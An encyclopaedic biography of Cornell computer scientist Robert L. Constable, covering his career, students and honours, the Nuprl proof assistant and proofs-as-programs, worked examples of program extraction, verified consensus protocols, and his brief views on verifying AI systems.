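# Robert L. Constable, Cornell computer scientist and creator of the Nuprl proof assistant

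## Education, career, students and honours

Robert L. Constable (born 1942) is an American computer scientist who has spent his academic career at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. He led the project that built Nuprl (pronounced "new pearl"), software for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, and was the founding dean of Cornell's Faculty of Computing and Information Science from 1999 to 2009. His research starts from the observation that a proof that a task can be done, if written in a logic that requires a method for doing it, also contains a program that does it. Programmers usually gain confidence in software by testing it, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, while a proof covers all of them. This can justify the considerable extra work of writing a proof for software that many people depend on, such as a database or a network protocol.

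### Types, constructive proofs and proof assistants

A type describes a kind of data or function, and a computer can use it to check that a program fits its purpose. Suppose a programmer declares that the function "double" takes a whole number and returns a whole number. If another line of the program passes it the word "seven", the compiler (the software that translates the program for the machine) rejects that line before the program runs. This simple type still allows mistakes, since a function that triples its input has the same type. A richer type can state the task completely, so that any program with that type is correct. For example, a type might require a function that takes a number greater than 1 and returns a list of primes whose product is that number. For the input 12, the list 2, 2, 3 meets the requirement; the list 3, 4 fails because 4 is not prime, and 2, 3 fails because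 the product is 6. Constable gave a fuller version of this example in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming*.

A constructive proof shows that something exists by giving a method for producing it. For example, the modern form of Euclid's argument shows how to find a prime larger than any given whole number. The method is to multiply together all the numbers from 1 up to the given one, add 1, and take the smallest factor of the result that is greater than 1. For the number 4, this gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25, whose smallest factor above 1 is 5. The method always works because dividing the result by any number from 2 up to the given one leaves a remainder of 1, so the factor must be larger than the given number, and the smallest factor above 1 is always prime. A programmer could type the argument into a computer more or less as it stands.

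Other proofs contain no program. One example proves that there are two irrational numbers (numbers that no fraction equals) such that the first raised to the power of the second is rational. Let s be √2 raised to the power √2. If s is rational, then √2 and √2 are the pair. If s is irrational, then s and √2 are the pair, because s raised to the power √2 is √2 squared, which is 2. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof gives no way to find out which. Mathematicians have determined that by other methods.

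A proof assistant is software that lets a person write a formal proof and checks every step. Suppose the user wants to show that 0 + n = n for every whole number n, and the system defines addition by two rules: m + 0 = m, and m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1. Neither rule states the claim directly, so the user chooses proof by induction. The assistant then replaces the goal with two smaller ones, both of which must be proved. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which is the first rule with m set to 0. The second is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, assuming that 0 + k = k. The second rule turns the left side into (0 + k) + 1, and the assumption turns that into k + 1.

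### Princeton and Wisconsin

Constable earned an A.B. from Princeton in 1964, where the logician Alonzo Church supervised his junior thesis. At the University of Wisconsin, he earned an M.A. in 1965 and a Ph.D. in 1968 under Stephen Kleene, who had been Church's doctoral student. Church and Kleene had both worked in the 1930s on what a machine could compute in principle, before general-purpose computers existed.

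Church contributed the λ-calculus, a minimal notation for functions. If ordinary addition is allowed, λx. x + x is the doubling function, and applying it to 3 means replacing x with 3, which gives 3 + 3. A memoir of Kleene in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1998) describes how the notation became important. Kurt Gödel came to Princeton in 1934 to lecture on his incompleteness theorem, whose proof relied on functions defined by recursion, meaning in terms of their own earlier values. Multiplication can be defined this way, with m · 1 = m and m · (n + 1) = m · n + m, so 3 · 2 = 3 · 1 + 3 = 6. Logicians wanted to know which functions are computable, and Church proposed that they are exactly the ones the λ-calculus can define. In 1940 he published a version of the calculus with types. The programming language inside Nuprl descends from this line of work.

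Kleene helped found the general theory of computable functions, and in 1945 he introduced realizability, which is even closer to Constable's later work. It explains the truth of a statement in constructive arithmetic by a computation that backs it up. To back up "A or B", the computation must identify which of the two holds and back up that one. To back up "for every x there is a y", it must turn any given x into a suitable y. For example, every whole number is either twice some number or twice some number plus one. Given 7, a computation that backs up this statement returns "twice plus one, with 3", since 7 = 2 × 3 + 1. Kleene was working on logic and was not trying to produce software, but the step from realizability to a machine that obtains useful programs from proofs is fairly short.

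Constable's doctoral thesis was titled *Extending and Refining Hierarchies of Computable Functions*, according to Academic Tree's *Robert L. Constable*. Such a hierarchy sorts computable functions into levels by what it takes to define or compute them. For example, multiplication sits above addition because it is repeated addition, and raising to a power sits above multiplication because it is repeated multiplication.

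### Posts at Cornell

Constable joined the Cornell faculty in 1968. His early work there stayed close to the subject of his thesis. BibSLEIGH, an index of computer science conferences, lists Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the theory of how much time and memory computations need, among Constable's co-authors. It also lists Constable as an editor of the 1973 and 1974 proceedings of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. During the 1970s his interest moved towards proving programs correct. *A Programming Logic*, a book he wrote with his student Michael O'Donnell, appeared in 1978. In 1979 he and Joseph Bates, who finished a doctorate under him that year, began the PRL project, which produced Nuprl.

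He chaired the Department of Computer Science before serving two five-year terms as dean, beginning in 1999. He continued to supervise students throughout, and Academic Tree gives degree years between 2000 and 2007 for nine of them.

After 2009 Constable returned to research and to teaching younger researchers. In 2010 he gave a course of lectures at the University of Oregon that led from the rules of constructive logic to the extraction of programs. When he returned the next year, he compared the theory behind Nuprl with the one behind Coq, the French proof assistant since renamed Rocq, which he thought the literature seldom did. *Design Issues for Implemented Type Theories* (Constable, 2011) traced their differences to the goals of their designers. The abstract for a further visit in 2015, *Two Lectures on Constructive Type Theory*, traces one of those differences to a disagreement between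 Church and the logician Haskell Curry. In Church's style every expression has a type from the start, so the function that returns its input unchanged is a different function for numbers than for words. In Curry's style the program comes first, and a single such function can have both types. Nuprl follows Curry, although Constable was a student of Church.

Constable remains a professor of computer science at Cornell. His later papers include one from 2019, written with Ariel Kellison and Mark Bickford, on Euclid's straightedge and compass constructions in type theory, and one from 2021 on constructive logic.

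### Students

Constable supervised more than forty doctoral students, according to Muehlhauser. Constable estimated that only about half worked with him on automated reasoning, the field that gets computers to construct and check logical arguments. In *Automated Reasoning*, his lecture on receiving the field's Herbrand Award in 2014, he thanked 21 of them by name for work that the award recognised. The 21 include O'Donnell and Bates, as well as Robert Harper and David Basin, who are probably the best known.

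Harper, who finished in 1985 and became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, helped design Standard ML, a programming language with a strict type system and a complete mathematical definition. He also helped design LF, a language for writing down the rules of many different logics so that one program can check proofs in all of them. Benjamin Pierce, one of Harper's doctoral students, led the writing of *Software Foundations*, a course on proof assistants that Constable singled out for praise to Muehlhauser.

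Basin turned to security and co-developed Tamarin, a program that analyses cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which two computers agree on secret keys. Researchers have applied it to TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, and to the protocol behind Apple's iMessage.

Edmund Clarke came to automated reasoning only after leaving Cornell. In his 1976 thesis he showed that, for certain features of programming languages, a standard method for proving programs correct has no good system of proof rules. In 1981 he and his student E. Allen Emerson proposed model checking, which needs no handwritten proof. A program explores every state that a finite design can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. Two traffic lights at a crossing, each either red or green, have four combinations, and the checker has to establish that the controller never makes both green at once.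 Real designs have vastly more states, and much of Clarke's later work was on ways to handle them. He shared the 2007 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Emerson and Joseph Sifakis. Model checking and interactive proof have proved useful together. In the 2014 lecture Constable listed model checkers among the tools that users of Coq and Nuprl run while writing specifications and attempting proofs.

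Kurt Mehlhorn (1974) became known for his work on algorithms and data structures. He was the driving force behind the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science in Saarbrücken and co-developed LEDA, a widely used library of efficient algorithms. Constable remarked in 2014 that Mehlhorn had only recently become interested in automated reasoning. Mehlhorn came to the subject through programs that return, with each answer, evidence that a much simpler program can check.

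Steven Muchnick and Allan Borodin worked outside the field. Muchnick, who also finished in 1974, worked on compilers. He led compiler groups for two processor designs, Hewlett-Packard's PA-RISC and Sun's SPARC, and wrote a standard treatise on compilers. Borodin, at the University of Toronto, became a leading figure in complexity theory and in the study of algorithms that must produce output before receiving all their input. His 1969 thesis concerned gaps in complexity, which occur at unusual time limits where raising the limit from t steps to 2 to the power t steps lets a machine compute nothing new. It is somewhat uncertain whether Borodin was Constable's student. Academic Tree lists him as one, while biographies of Borodin name Hartmanis as the supervisor. Constable had been at Cornell for about a year when Borodin finished, so his share in the supervision was probably small.

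### Collaborators

Much of the later work came from a small and stable group. In the award lecture, Constable described Mark Bickford, a long-time collaborator, and the research staff members Richard Eaton and Vincent Rahli as "the heart of Nuprl" and of the group's work on distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Bickford kept extending Nuprl's automatic rewriting of formulas and co-wrote much of the theory. Rahli was first author of a series of papers on EventML, a language for specifying and building systems that keep working when some of their machines crash.

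Christoph Kreitz wrote the 2002 manual for Nuprl 5. He and Jens Otten also wrote JProver, an automatic prover for MetaPRL, a system related to Nuprl. Coq used JProver for a time as well. Stuart Allen, one of the 21 students in the lecture, became a regular co-author and worked on Nuprl's semantics, the exact mathematical account of what its types stand for.

### Honours

Constable held a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1990–91. In 1995 the Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional society, made him a Fellow for contributions to logic and its computational side, and especially for "providing mechanical assistance in problem solving through the software system Nuprl", according to the citation reproduced in a publication database's entry *Robert L. Constable*.

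Constable received the Herbrand Award, the honour most specific to his field, on 19 July 2014 at a conference in Vienna. CADE Inc., which oversees the International Conference on Automated Deduction, established the award in 1992 for exceptional contributions to automated deduction. Clarke, his former student, had won it in 2008. Constable's citation, printed in the Association for Automated Reasoning's *Newsletter No. 107* (2014), recognises his contributions to the foundations of computational type theory (the constructive logic and programming language that Nuprl implements), the creation of Nuprl, the development of correct-by-construction programming, and the use of this work to verify and generate computer systems, including distributed ones. In correct-by-construction programming, a programmer derives software from a complete formal specification or checks it against one while building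 it.

The citation calls Nuprl the first theorem prover based on constructive type theory, but other kinds of proof checkers came earlier. Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath was already using types to check proofs in the late 1960s, and in the lecture Constable thanked de Bruijn and Peter Andrews for having "made us brave" about automating type theory. Constable told Muehlhauser that work on correct-by-construction programming went back to the late 1960s and early 1970s, well before Nuprl, so his part in it is better described as development than invention.

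The award commemorates Jacques Herbrand, a French logician who died in 1931 at the age of 23. In part of his lecture, Constable described Herbrand as a kindred spirit. Herbrand had come close to proving the completeness theorem, which states that every logically valid formula has a proof, but he would not take the non-constructive step it required, and Gödel proved it instead. Constable and Bickford had just published a constructive completeness theorem for intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive proofs, and Constable suggested that Herbrand might have found that theorem first.

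## Proofs as programs and the Nuprl system

Kleene's realizability implied that every constructive proof in arithmetic yields a program. In a 1971 paper for the congress of the International Federation for Information Processing, Constable suggested putting this to practical use. A programmer would write proofs in a constructive logic and a computer would run them, so the logic would be a programming language. Constable and Bates later called this principle "proofs as programs".

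Other people had similar ideas at about the same time, so Constable shares the credit. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger's *Toward Automatic Program Synthesis*, published in March 1971, also described extracting a program from a proof, but emphasized getting a machine to construct programs automatically. In 1970, the mathematician Errett Bishop had proposed using constructive logic as a programming language, as Constable, Allen and colleagues acknowledged in *Implementing Mathematics with The Nuprl Proof Development System* (1985). It took Constable and his students another thirteen years to reach Nuprl.

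### From PL/CV to Nuprl

Constable's first working system, PL/CV, checked arguments about existing programs. Its design began in 1975, and Constable, O'Donnell and Johnson (1978) described its logic in *A programming logic with an introduction to the PL/CV verifier*. The user wrote a program in a teaching dialect of IBM's PL/I language and added claims about what was true at each point, with arguments for them.

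For example, a program can divide 17 by 5 by repeated subtraction. It starts with a quotient q = 0 and a remainder r = 17, then adds 1 to q and takes 5 from r until r is less than 5. The pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), then (2, 7), then (3, 2), so the answer is 3 remainder 2. The equation 17 = 5q + r is true at the start, and it remains true after every pass because each pass adds 5 to 5q and takes 5 from r.

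A 1979 paper on PL/CV used Euclid's division algorithm as one of two test cases, according to the abstract in the *PL/CV* entry of HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages. PL/CV had no theorem prover, so the user supplied the argument and the computer only checked it, at 5 to 20 lines a second. Constable's group taught with a later version, PL/CV2. It went well in a second-year discrete mathematics course, but the amount of formalism overwhelmed students in an introductory programming course.

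The PRL project reversed the order of work, so that the programmer would first write a specification and prove that it could be met, and the system would then extract a program from the proof. In his 1979 thesis, Bates had proposed the refinement proof, which starts from the goal and uses rules to replace each goal with simpler subgoals, along with ways of extracting reasonably efficient code from the result. The group built a first system of this kind, Lambda-PRL, in 1982. Nuprl, or version "nu", was in use by June 1984. Its much richer logic, a constructive type theory in the style of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, let users write specifications about nearly any kind of mathematical object.

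### Statements as types

In Nuprl, a statement is a type whose members are the evidence for it, and proving the statement means constructing a member of that type. Evidence for "A and B" is a pair containing evidence for A and evidence for B. Evidence for "A or B" is the same as in Kleene's realizability. Evidence for "A implies B" is a function that turns any evidence for A into evidence for B.

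Exact specifications, such as the one for lists of primes with a given product, also need dependent types, which mention particular values. If the specification is "for every n there is an r with a certain property", the function that computes r from n also returns evidence that this particular r has the property.

*Two Lectures on Constructive Type Theory* contains a short refinement proof of A ⇒ (B ⇒ A). The proof needs only one rule for "implies": to prove P ⇒ Q, assume some evidence x for P and prove Q. The rule also supplies the beginning of a program, "λx.", followed by a gap that the rest of the proof fills.

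| Assumptions | Goal | Program so far |
|---|---|---|
| none | A ⇒ (B ⇒ A) | λx. (gap) |
| x is evidence for A | B ⇒ A | λx.λy. (gap) |
| x is evidence for A, y is evidence for B | A | λx.λy.x |

In the last row the goal is A, and x is already evidence for A, so x fills the gap. The finished program, λx.λy.x, takes two inputs one after the other and returns the first. Given 3 and then 8, it returns 3. Once the user has chosen rules down to the last row, the computer works back up, filling in the gaps.

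This approach is also why Nuprl has no general proof of "A or not A". The rules for "or" require the user to choose which side to prove, and the user knows nothing about A that would settle the choice.

### The 1986 book

Prentice-Hall published *Implementing Mathematics* in 1986. Its twelve authors were Constable, Stuart Allen, Mark Bromley, Rance Cleaveland, James Cremer, Robert Harper, Douglas Howe, Todd Knoblock, Nax Paul Mendler, Prakash Panangaden, James Sasaki and Scott Smith. In the preface, Constable calls Bates, who was not an author, a chief architect of the system and describes the manuscript as "replete with Joe's ideas". The book opens with a tutorial that builds type theory from the λ-calculus, followed by a reference manual and then research chapters. These chapters include a library of results that the group had developed in Nuprl on finite sets, real analysis and other subjects.

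The user worked at a screen with a mouse, which was still unusual in 1984. One of the book's exercises is to prove that for any whole numbers x and y there is a z that equals 0 if x < y and 1 otherwise. The user types the goal and then the rule "intro" twice, which moves x and y into the list of assumptions. Using "intro" again would require a value for z, and no single value always works. The user therefore adds the claim that x is either less than y or not, which Nuprl proves automatically, using its built-in arithmetic. The rule "elim" then splits the proof into two cases, and the user enters 0 for z in the first and 1 in the second. The program in this proof is "if x < y then 0, else 1".

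Larger proofs would take far too long at this rate, so users also wrote tactics, which are programs that construct parts of proofs. A faulty tactic could fail to find a proof but could not produce a false one, because every step still had to follow the rules of the logic. The extracted programs were slow, and Nuprl had no compiler for them, although the system contained about 60,000 lines of Lisp. Constable and colleagues conceded that it could be "very inefficient".

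### Extracting a square root program

Every whole number n has an integer square root, a whole number r with r² ≤ n < (r+1)². For n = 10 it is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The book works through this example, and Kreitz's *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm* gives a shorter version of the proof by induction.

For n = 0, choose r = 0, since 0 ≤ 0 < 1. For any larger n, assume that r is the root of n − 1, and compare (r+1)² with n. If (r+1)² is at most n, then r + 1 is the root of n. It cannot be too small, because n − 1 was less than (r+1)², so n is at most (r+1)² and therefore less than (r+2)². If (r+1)² is greater than n, then r is still the root. Apart from notation, Nuprl extracts this program:

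```
sqrt(n) = 0                  if n = 0
otherwise let r = sqrt(n - 1)
sqrt(n) = r + 1              if (r + 1)² ≤ n
sqrt(n) = r                  if not
```

The induction has become a function that calls itself, and the case split has become an "if". To find the integer square root of 10, the program calls itself down to sqrt(0) = 0, then computes the root for each n up to 10. The root rises to 1 at n = 1, to 2 at n = 4 and to 3 at n = 9. At n = 10, the program returns 3 because 4² = 16 is greater than 10.

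The book's informal account of this proof mistakenly swaps the last two cases, taking the old root when n equals (r+1)² and the new one when n is smaller. The formal proof a few pages later has them right, since Nuprl would not have accepted the swapped version. The 1995 web edition of the section, *Example from Elementary Number Theory*, still had the mistake.

A proof guarantees that the program is correct, but not that it is fast. This program calls itself once for every number below n, so finding the root of a million takes a million and one calls. Kreitz got a much faster program by proving the same theorem with a different induction, which assumes the result for n ÷ 4 (ignoring any remainder) instead of n − 1. If r is the root of n ÷ 4, then the root of n is either 2r or 2r + 1, and one comparison decides between them. For n = 10, the program has to find the root of 2, which requires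 the root of 0. The root of 0 is 0, the root of 2 is 1, and the root of 10 is either 2 or 3. Since 3² = 9 is not more than 10, it is 3. Finding the root of a million now takes eleven calls. A programmer who wants an efficient program still has to think of an efficient method, but can express it as a proof.

### Programs before types

Nuprl's main design choice, following Curry, was to start from the untyped program, so the user has to prove which types it belongs to and may even have to prove that an expression is a type. In the proof assistants Coq and Agda, a type checker settles these questions automatically before the proof starts. Constable explained in 2011 that in Nuprl a goal might not make sense until somebody has proved it.

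One example of the difference is a program that takes a whole number n and returns 0 if 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes, and the word "no" if it is not. For n = 3 it returns 0, because 10 = 3 + 7. The program always returns a number if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and in Nuprl a proof of the conjecture would show that the program has the type "function from whole numbers to whole numbers". Coq rejects the program as it stands, because one branch returns a number and the other a word.

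Few people need that program, but ordinary mathematics has many expressions whose meaning depends on a proof. For example, 1/(x − y) is a number only if x and y differ. The Cornell group modeled their work on Bishop's constructive mathematics but thought its notation was too complex for a type checker. They followed an early idea of Martin-Löf's, which he later gave up.

Nuprl can handle partial functions, which may run forever on some inputs. A program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number with some property will never stop if there is no such number. Coq and Agda require every function to finish. Nuprl has a type for computations that produce a whole number if they finish, so its users can reason about programs like those people write in ordinary languages. Constable's *Two Lectures* cites Manuel Blum's theorem that some functions have much shorter programs in a language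 that allows computations to run forever.

Nuprl also lets the user define a quotient type, which keeps the members of an existing type but changes which of them count as equal. In the whole numbers modulo 5, for example, 7 and 2 are equal, and a program can still add and multiply ordinary numbers. An intersection type contains the programs that belong to several types at once, such as the function that returns its input unchanged. Alexei Kopylov, another Cornell doctoral student, developed a dependent version of intersection types and used it to define records and the objects of object-oriented programming.

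Nuprl requires users to do extra proving. In one short example in the book, the user has to show three times that the same A is a type, a repetition that Constable and colleagues called an "inherent difficulty" of their style. Tactics can complete most of these proofs, but no algorithm can complete all of them. If the proof is lost, a Nuprl program such as λx.λy.x does not contain enough information for a machine to reconstruct why it has its type. A Coq proof is itself a typed program, which a small checker can verify again without further information.

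### Is the theory sound?

Nuprl has many rules, and its designers kept adding types, each with its own rules. A single bad rule could let a user prove something false, and every program extracted from such a proof would be suspect. The group guarded against this with a semantics for Nuprl, which Allen worked out in his 1987 thesis. Harper gave an alternative definition of it. Allen's definition specifies, for each type, which programs belong to it and which of them are equal. A rule is sound if, under this definition, it never leads from true statements to a false one.

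For a long time these arguments existed only on paper, where mistakes are easy to miss. In 2014 Abhishek Anand and Vincent Rahli formalised the definition in Coq and proved the key rules correct, as Constable reported in the *Two Lectures*. Their work is strong evidence for the theory, since an error in one of those rules would now require an error in Coq or in the definition itself. It does not cover Nuprl's Lisp code, which could still apply a sound rule incorrectly.

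### Was Nuprl the first of its kind?

The Herbrand citation describes Nuprl as the first theorem prover based on constructive type theory. Whether it was first depends on what counts as such a prover, because most of Nuprl's ingredients already existed. The square root example helps to separate those ingredients.

A user of de Bruijn's Automath could have written out the whole proof and had a computer check it. The Nuprl group took the principle of statements as types partly from Automath. But Automath was built to check mathematics and could not turn the proof into a program that returns 3 for 10. Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner's group built in the 1970s, had interactive proofs, tactics and the language ML for writing tactics, all of which Nuprl adopted. Its logic was for reasoning about programs, so the user would have written the square root function first and then proved facts about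 it. A user of the prover that Robert Boyer and J Moore developed in the 1970s would have done the same. That prover was much better than Nuprl at finding inductions by itself, but its logic could not express "there is an r", so there was no program to extract from the proof.

Computer scientists in Gothenburg were also trying to make Martin-Löf's theory usable at the time, and Lambda-PRL had already extracted programs from proofs. The new part in 1984 was Nuprl's combination of a type theory broad enough for most of mathematics, tactics to make the proofs manageable, and an evaluator that ran them. The citation is reasonable if it refers to this combination.

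### Later versions and descendants

According to the 2002 slides *The Nuprl Proof Development System*, Nuprl 3 (1987 to 1994) was used mainly to solve mathematical problems, and Nuprl 4 to verify systems. The best-known result from the mathematical period is probably Chetan Murthy's work on Higman's lemma. The lemma states that in any infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet, some word either equals an earlier one or can be turned into it by deleting letters. The usual proof is not constructive, but in his 1990 thesis Murthy used a method of the logician Harvey Friedman's to translate such a proof into a constructive one, which contains a program. Murthy later became one of the main developers of Coq. Hardware designers' problems also provided early test cases, according to a grant description on Grantome, a research funding database.

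Several other systems adopted Nuprl's theory. Oyster, at Edinburgh, used the 1984 version. MetaPRL, which Jason Hickey described in his 2001 Cornell thesis, is a framework for many logics, including an old version of Nuprl's, with a faster and more modular system of tactics. JonPRL and RedPRL came later. RedPRL is an experimental system that combines Nuprl's approach with cubical type theory, in which a proof that two things are equal behaves like a path between two points.

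Cornell's PRL Project still maintains Nuprl, and the supported version is Nuprl 5, whose design dates from 2000. There is little public sign of new work in it from 2025 or 2026, and its following is far smaller than that of Rocq or Lean, a newer proof assistant that began at Microsoft Research. Rocq was used for the verified C compiler that Xavier Leroy began and for Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Both systems have type checkers of the kind that Nuprl's designers decided against. Lean does, however, have built-in quotient types, which Nuprl also offered and which Constable said in 2015 other type theories had not adopted.

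## Correct-by-construction software and Constable's views on AI

After testing Nuprl on a square root program, Constable's group used it for software in which mistakes have more serious consequences, and described the results as correct by construction. *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (Bickford, Constable and colleagues, 2011) used the term for programs extracted from proofs. In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Constable explained that he also applied the term to programs that somebody writes directly and a proof assistant checks.

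### A program is only as good as its specification

Constable's example was a function called "factor", which takes a whole number greater than 1 and returns a list of pairs. Each pair contains a prime and its exponent, the power to which the prime is raised. For example:

```
factor(24,750) = [(2,1), (3,2), (5,3), (11,1)]
```

This is right because 2 × 3² × 5³ × 11 = 2 × 9 × 125 × 11 = 24,750. Constable gave Muehlhauser this type for the function:

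```
(n:N++) -> (lst:List[Prime x Nat] where n = prod(lst))
```

Here N++ is the type of whole numbers greater than 1, Nat is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, and "prod" multiplies out a list of pairs. The function must therefore turn any n greater than 1 into a list of pairs, each a prime and its exponent, that multiplies out to n. Constable thought first-year students could write such a function quite easily if they had a fast test for primes.

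A function of this type never returns a list with the wrong product, but the type does not determine which list it returns. For 12, the obvious answer is [(2,2), (3,1)]. The lists [(3,1), (2,2)] and [(2,1), (2,1), (3,1)] also have the right type, and so does [(2,2), (3,1), (7,0)], because 7 to the power 0 is 1.

This could cause an error in another program that uses the list. The usual way to count a number's divisors is to add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results. For [(2,2), (3,1)], this gives 3 × 2 = 6, which is correct because the divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. For [(2,1), (2,1), (3,1)], it gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the second program would be wrong even though a proof assistant had accepted "factor".

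A person has to notice the gap before it can be fixed. One remedy is to require in the type that the primes increase along the list and that every exponent be at least 1, so that only one list fits each number. Constable suggested a separate function, "normalize", that puts any factorization into a standard form, with the primes in order and each raised to the highest possible power.

Constable also warned that specifications depend on assumptions about the environment, such as how the computers in a network are connected. If the network changes unexpectedly, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the system works, so he thought it very important to write the assumptions down. Unlike programs that communicate over a network, some programs depend on very little outside themselves. One example is a program that finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, which for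 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. The Cornell group posted this problem on its website for newcomers, with a complete proof.

### Getting several computers to agree

The group mainly applied its work to databases that keep copies of the same data on several machines, so that the data survive if one fails. The copies must handle requests in the same order. Suppose an account holds $100, and the bank receives a $50 deposit at about the time it adds 10% interest. A machine that handles the deposit first ends up with $165, and one that adds the interest first ends up with $160. A consensus protocol lets the machines agree on one answer, such as which request comes next, even if some of them crash and messages arrive late.

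Paxos, a widely used consensus protocol by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, works by majority votes:

1. A machine that wants to propose an answer picks a number higher than any it has seen and asks the others to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers.
2. Each machine that promises also reports the latest proposal it has accepted, if any.
3. Once a majority has promised, the proposer asks them to accept an answer. If they reported any earlier proposals, it must use the answer from the one with the highest number. Otherwise it can choose.
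4. The answer is final when a majority has accepted it.

Suppose there are three machines, A, B and C. A and B accept proposal 1, "deposit first", and then A crashes. C has received no messages about this, so it starts proposal 2 to propose "interest first". It needs promises from two machines, which can only be B and C itself. B reports that it has accepted "deposit first", so C has to propose that too. The rule works because any two majorities share at least one machine. Multi-Paxos repeats the procedure for each later request and usually saves time by keeping the same proposer.

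A consensus protocol's rules are short, but a machine can crash at any step, and messages can arrive in a vast number of orders. Testers can try only a few of these combinations, which makes consensus a good candidate for proof.

Nuprl's earlier programs took an input and returned an output. A network of machines keeps running and has no single output, so the group needed another kind of specification. In Bickford and Constable's event theory, a specification describes which histories of events are acceptable. An event happens at one machine, which either receives a message or takes an action of its own. Because there is no shared clock, one event comes before another only if both happened at the same machine in that order, or if a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. A constructive proof that there is a program producing only acceptable histories contains such a program.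 A person still has to guide Nuprl to the proof, although Bickford and colleagues found that tactics and a large library of earlier results could "almost" automate quite a few proofs.

Their example was a sender that has to get a sequence of bits to a receiver. The designer can specify it in terms of knowledge: the sender stops repeating a bit once it knows that the receiver has it, for example from an acknowledgement. The theory also explicitly assumes that every message arrives exactly as it was sent, the kind of assumption Constable told people to write down. The proof's guarantee would not hold if a faulty cable changed a bit on the way.

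The group wrote the Multi-Paxos protocol in EventML, whose tools translated it into a program and a formula describing the program's behaviour. The group then used Nuprl to prove from the formula that machines never settle on different answers. People supplied Lamport's algorithm, and Nuprl was used to prove their version correct, not to discover the algorithm from a description of the goal. The proof does not guarantee that the machines will always reach an answer. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson had shown in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash.

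In *Developing Correctly Replicated Databases Using Formal Tools* (2014), Schiper, Rahli and colleagues describe two replicated databases they built on this work. In one, a main copy handles requests and passes them to backups, and the machines use the consensus protocol only after a failure, to agree on which of them will carry on. In the other, the protocol puts every request in order. On one of two standard tests, they performed competitively with popular databases. Each machine still stored its data in existing, unverified database software, so the proof covers the agreement between copies, not the whole system.

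Constable told Muehlhauser that the group had also made the protocol "attack-tolerant". This approach uses several different programs that meet the same specification, so an attacker who finds a weakness in one may not be able to use it against the others. In his Herbrand lecture, Constable listed the Multi-Paxos work as a milestone alongside seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

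Other groups soon verified similar systems with different tools, and their experience supports both of Constable's warnings. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols themselves, which is a good result for the proofs, but such bugs can still crash a user's server. The bugs came from incomplete specifications, faults in the verification tools and wrong assumptions about the unverified software around the proved parts.

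### The case against program verification

Some computer scientists doubted from the start that proofs could make software trustworthy. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was "bound to fail". In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues listen to its proof, referees read it, and others find new proofs, generalize the result and use it. This process also exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's.

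Nobody does this with program verifications, which are long, dull and almost impossible to read. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could only take them on faith or reject them. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing. They also feared that designers who thought a system was provably correct would remove its safeguards, making any failure worse.

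Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineering without verification to an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts wanted. Lipton recounted in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of 46 classics of computer science, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach". Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social activity but argued that formal verification can be part of it.

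The objection is weaker against proofs that a computer checks. A proof assistant catches the kind of mistake Kempe made, and people who trust the assistant don't need to read every step, but they do need to read the specification. The type of "factor" is one line long, and a colleague reading it for a few minutes might well ask about [(2,1), (2,1), (3,1)]. The specification for a database is much longer, and De Millo and colleagues were right that its readers can miss things.

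Constable largely agreed with the critics about the problem of change. In *Two Lectures on Constructive Type Theory* he wrote that deployed systems and their surroundings keep changing, so somebody has to redo the proofs, often after the original authors have left. He knew of no convincing technology for this in 2015.

### Constable on AI

Muehlhauser asked whether correct-by-construction methods could be applied to AI. Constable answered that proof assistants are a form of AI, since they rely on automated reasoning tools that AI researchers developed. He said the answer for this kind of AI was "a clear yes", because his colleagues were already using Coq to check new rules for Nuprl.

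He thought machine learning was different, because its systems are judged by how well they perform. His example was his own group's work on translating Nuprl proofs into English. Amanda Holland-Minkley, Regina Barzilay and Constable published a method in 1999, and in 2002 Barzilay and Lillian Lee used machine learning to improve the wording. Nobody has a formal specification of good English, so there is little to prove about such a system.

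If an accurate translation were critical, Constable would work out the formal meaning of the English and compare it with the original, still without trying to prove the learning algorithm correct. For example, the theorem might be that for every number there is a larger prime, while the system writes "there is a prime larger than every number". The sentence reads well, but the comparison would show that it makes a different claim, which is false.

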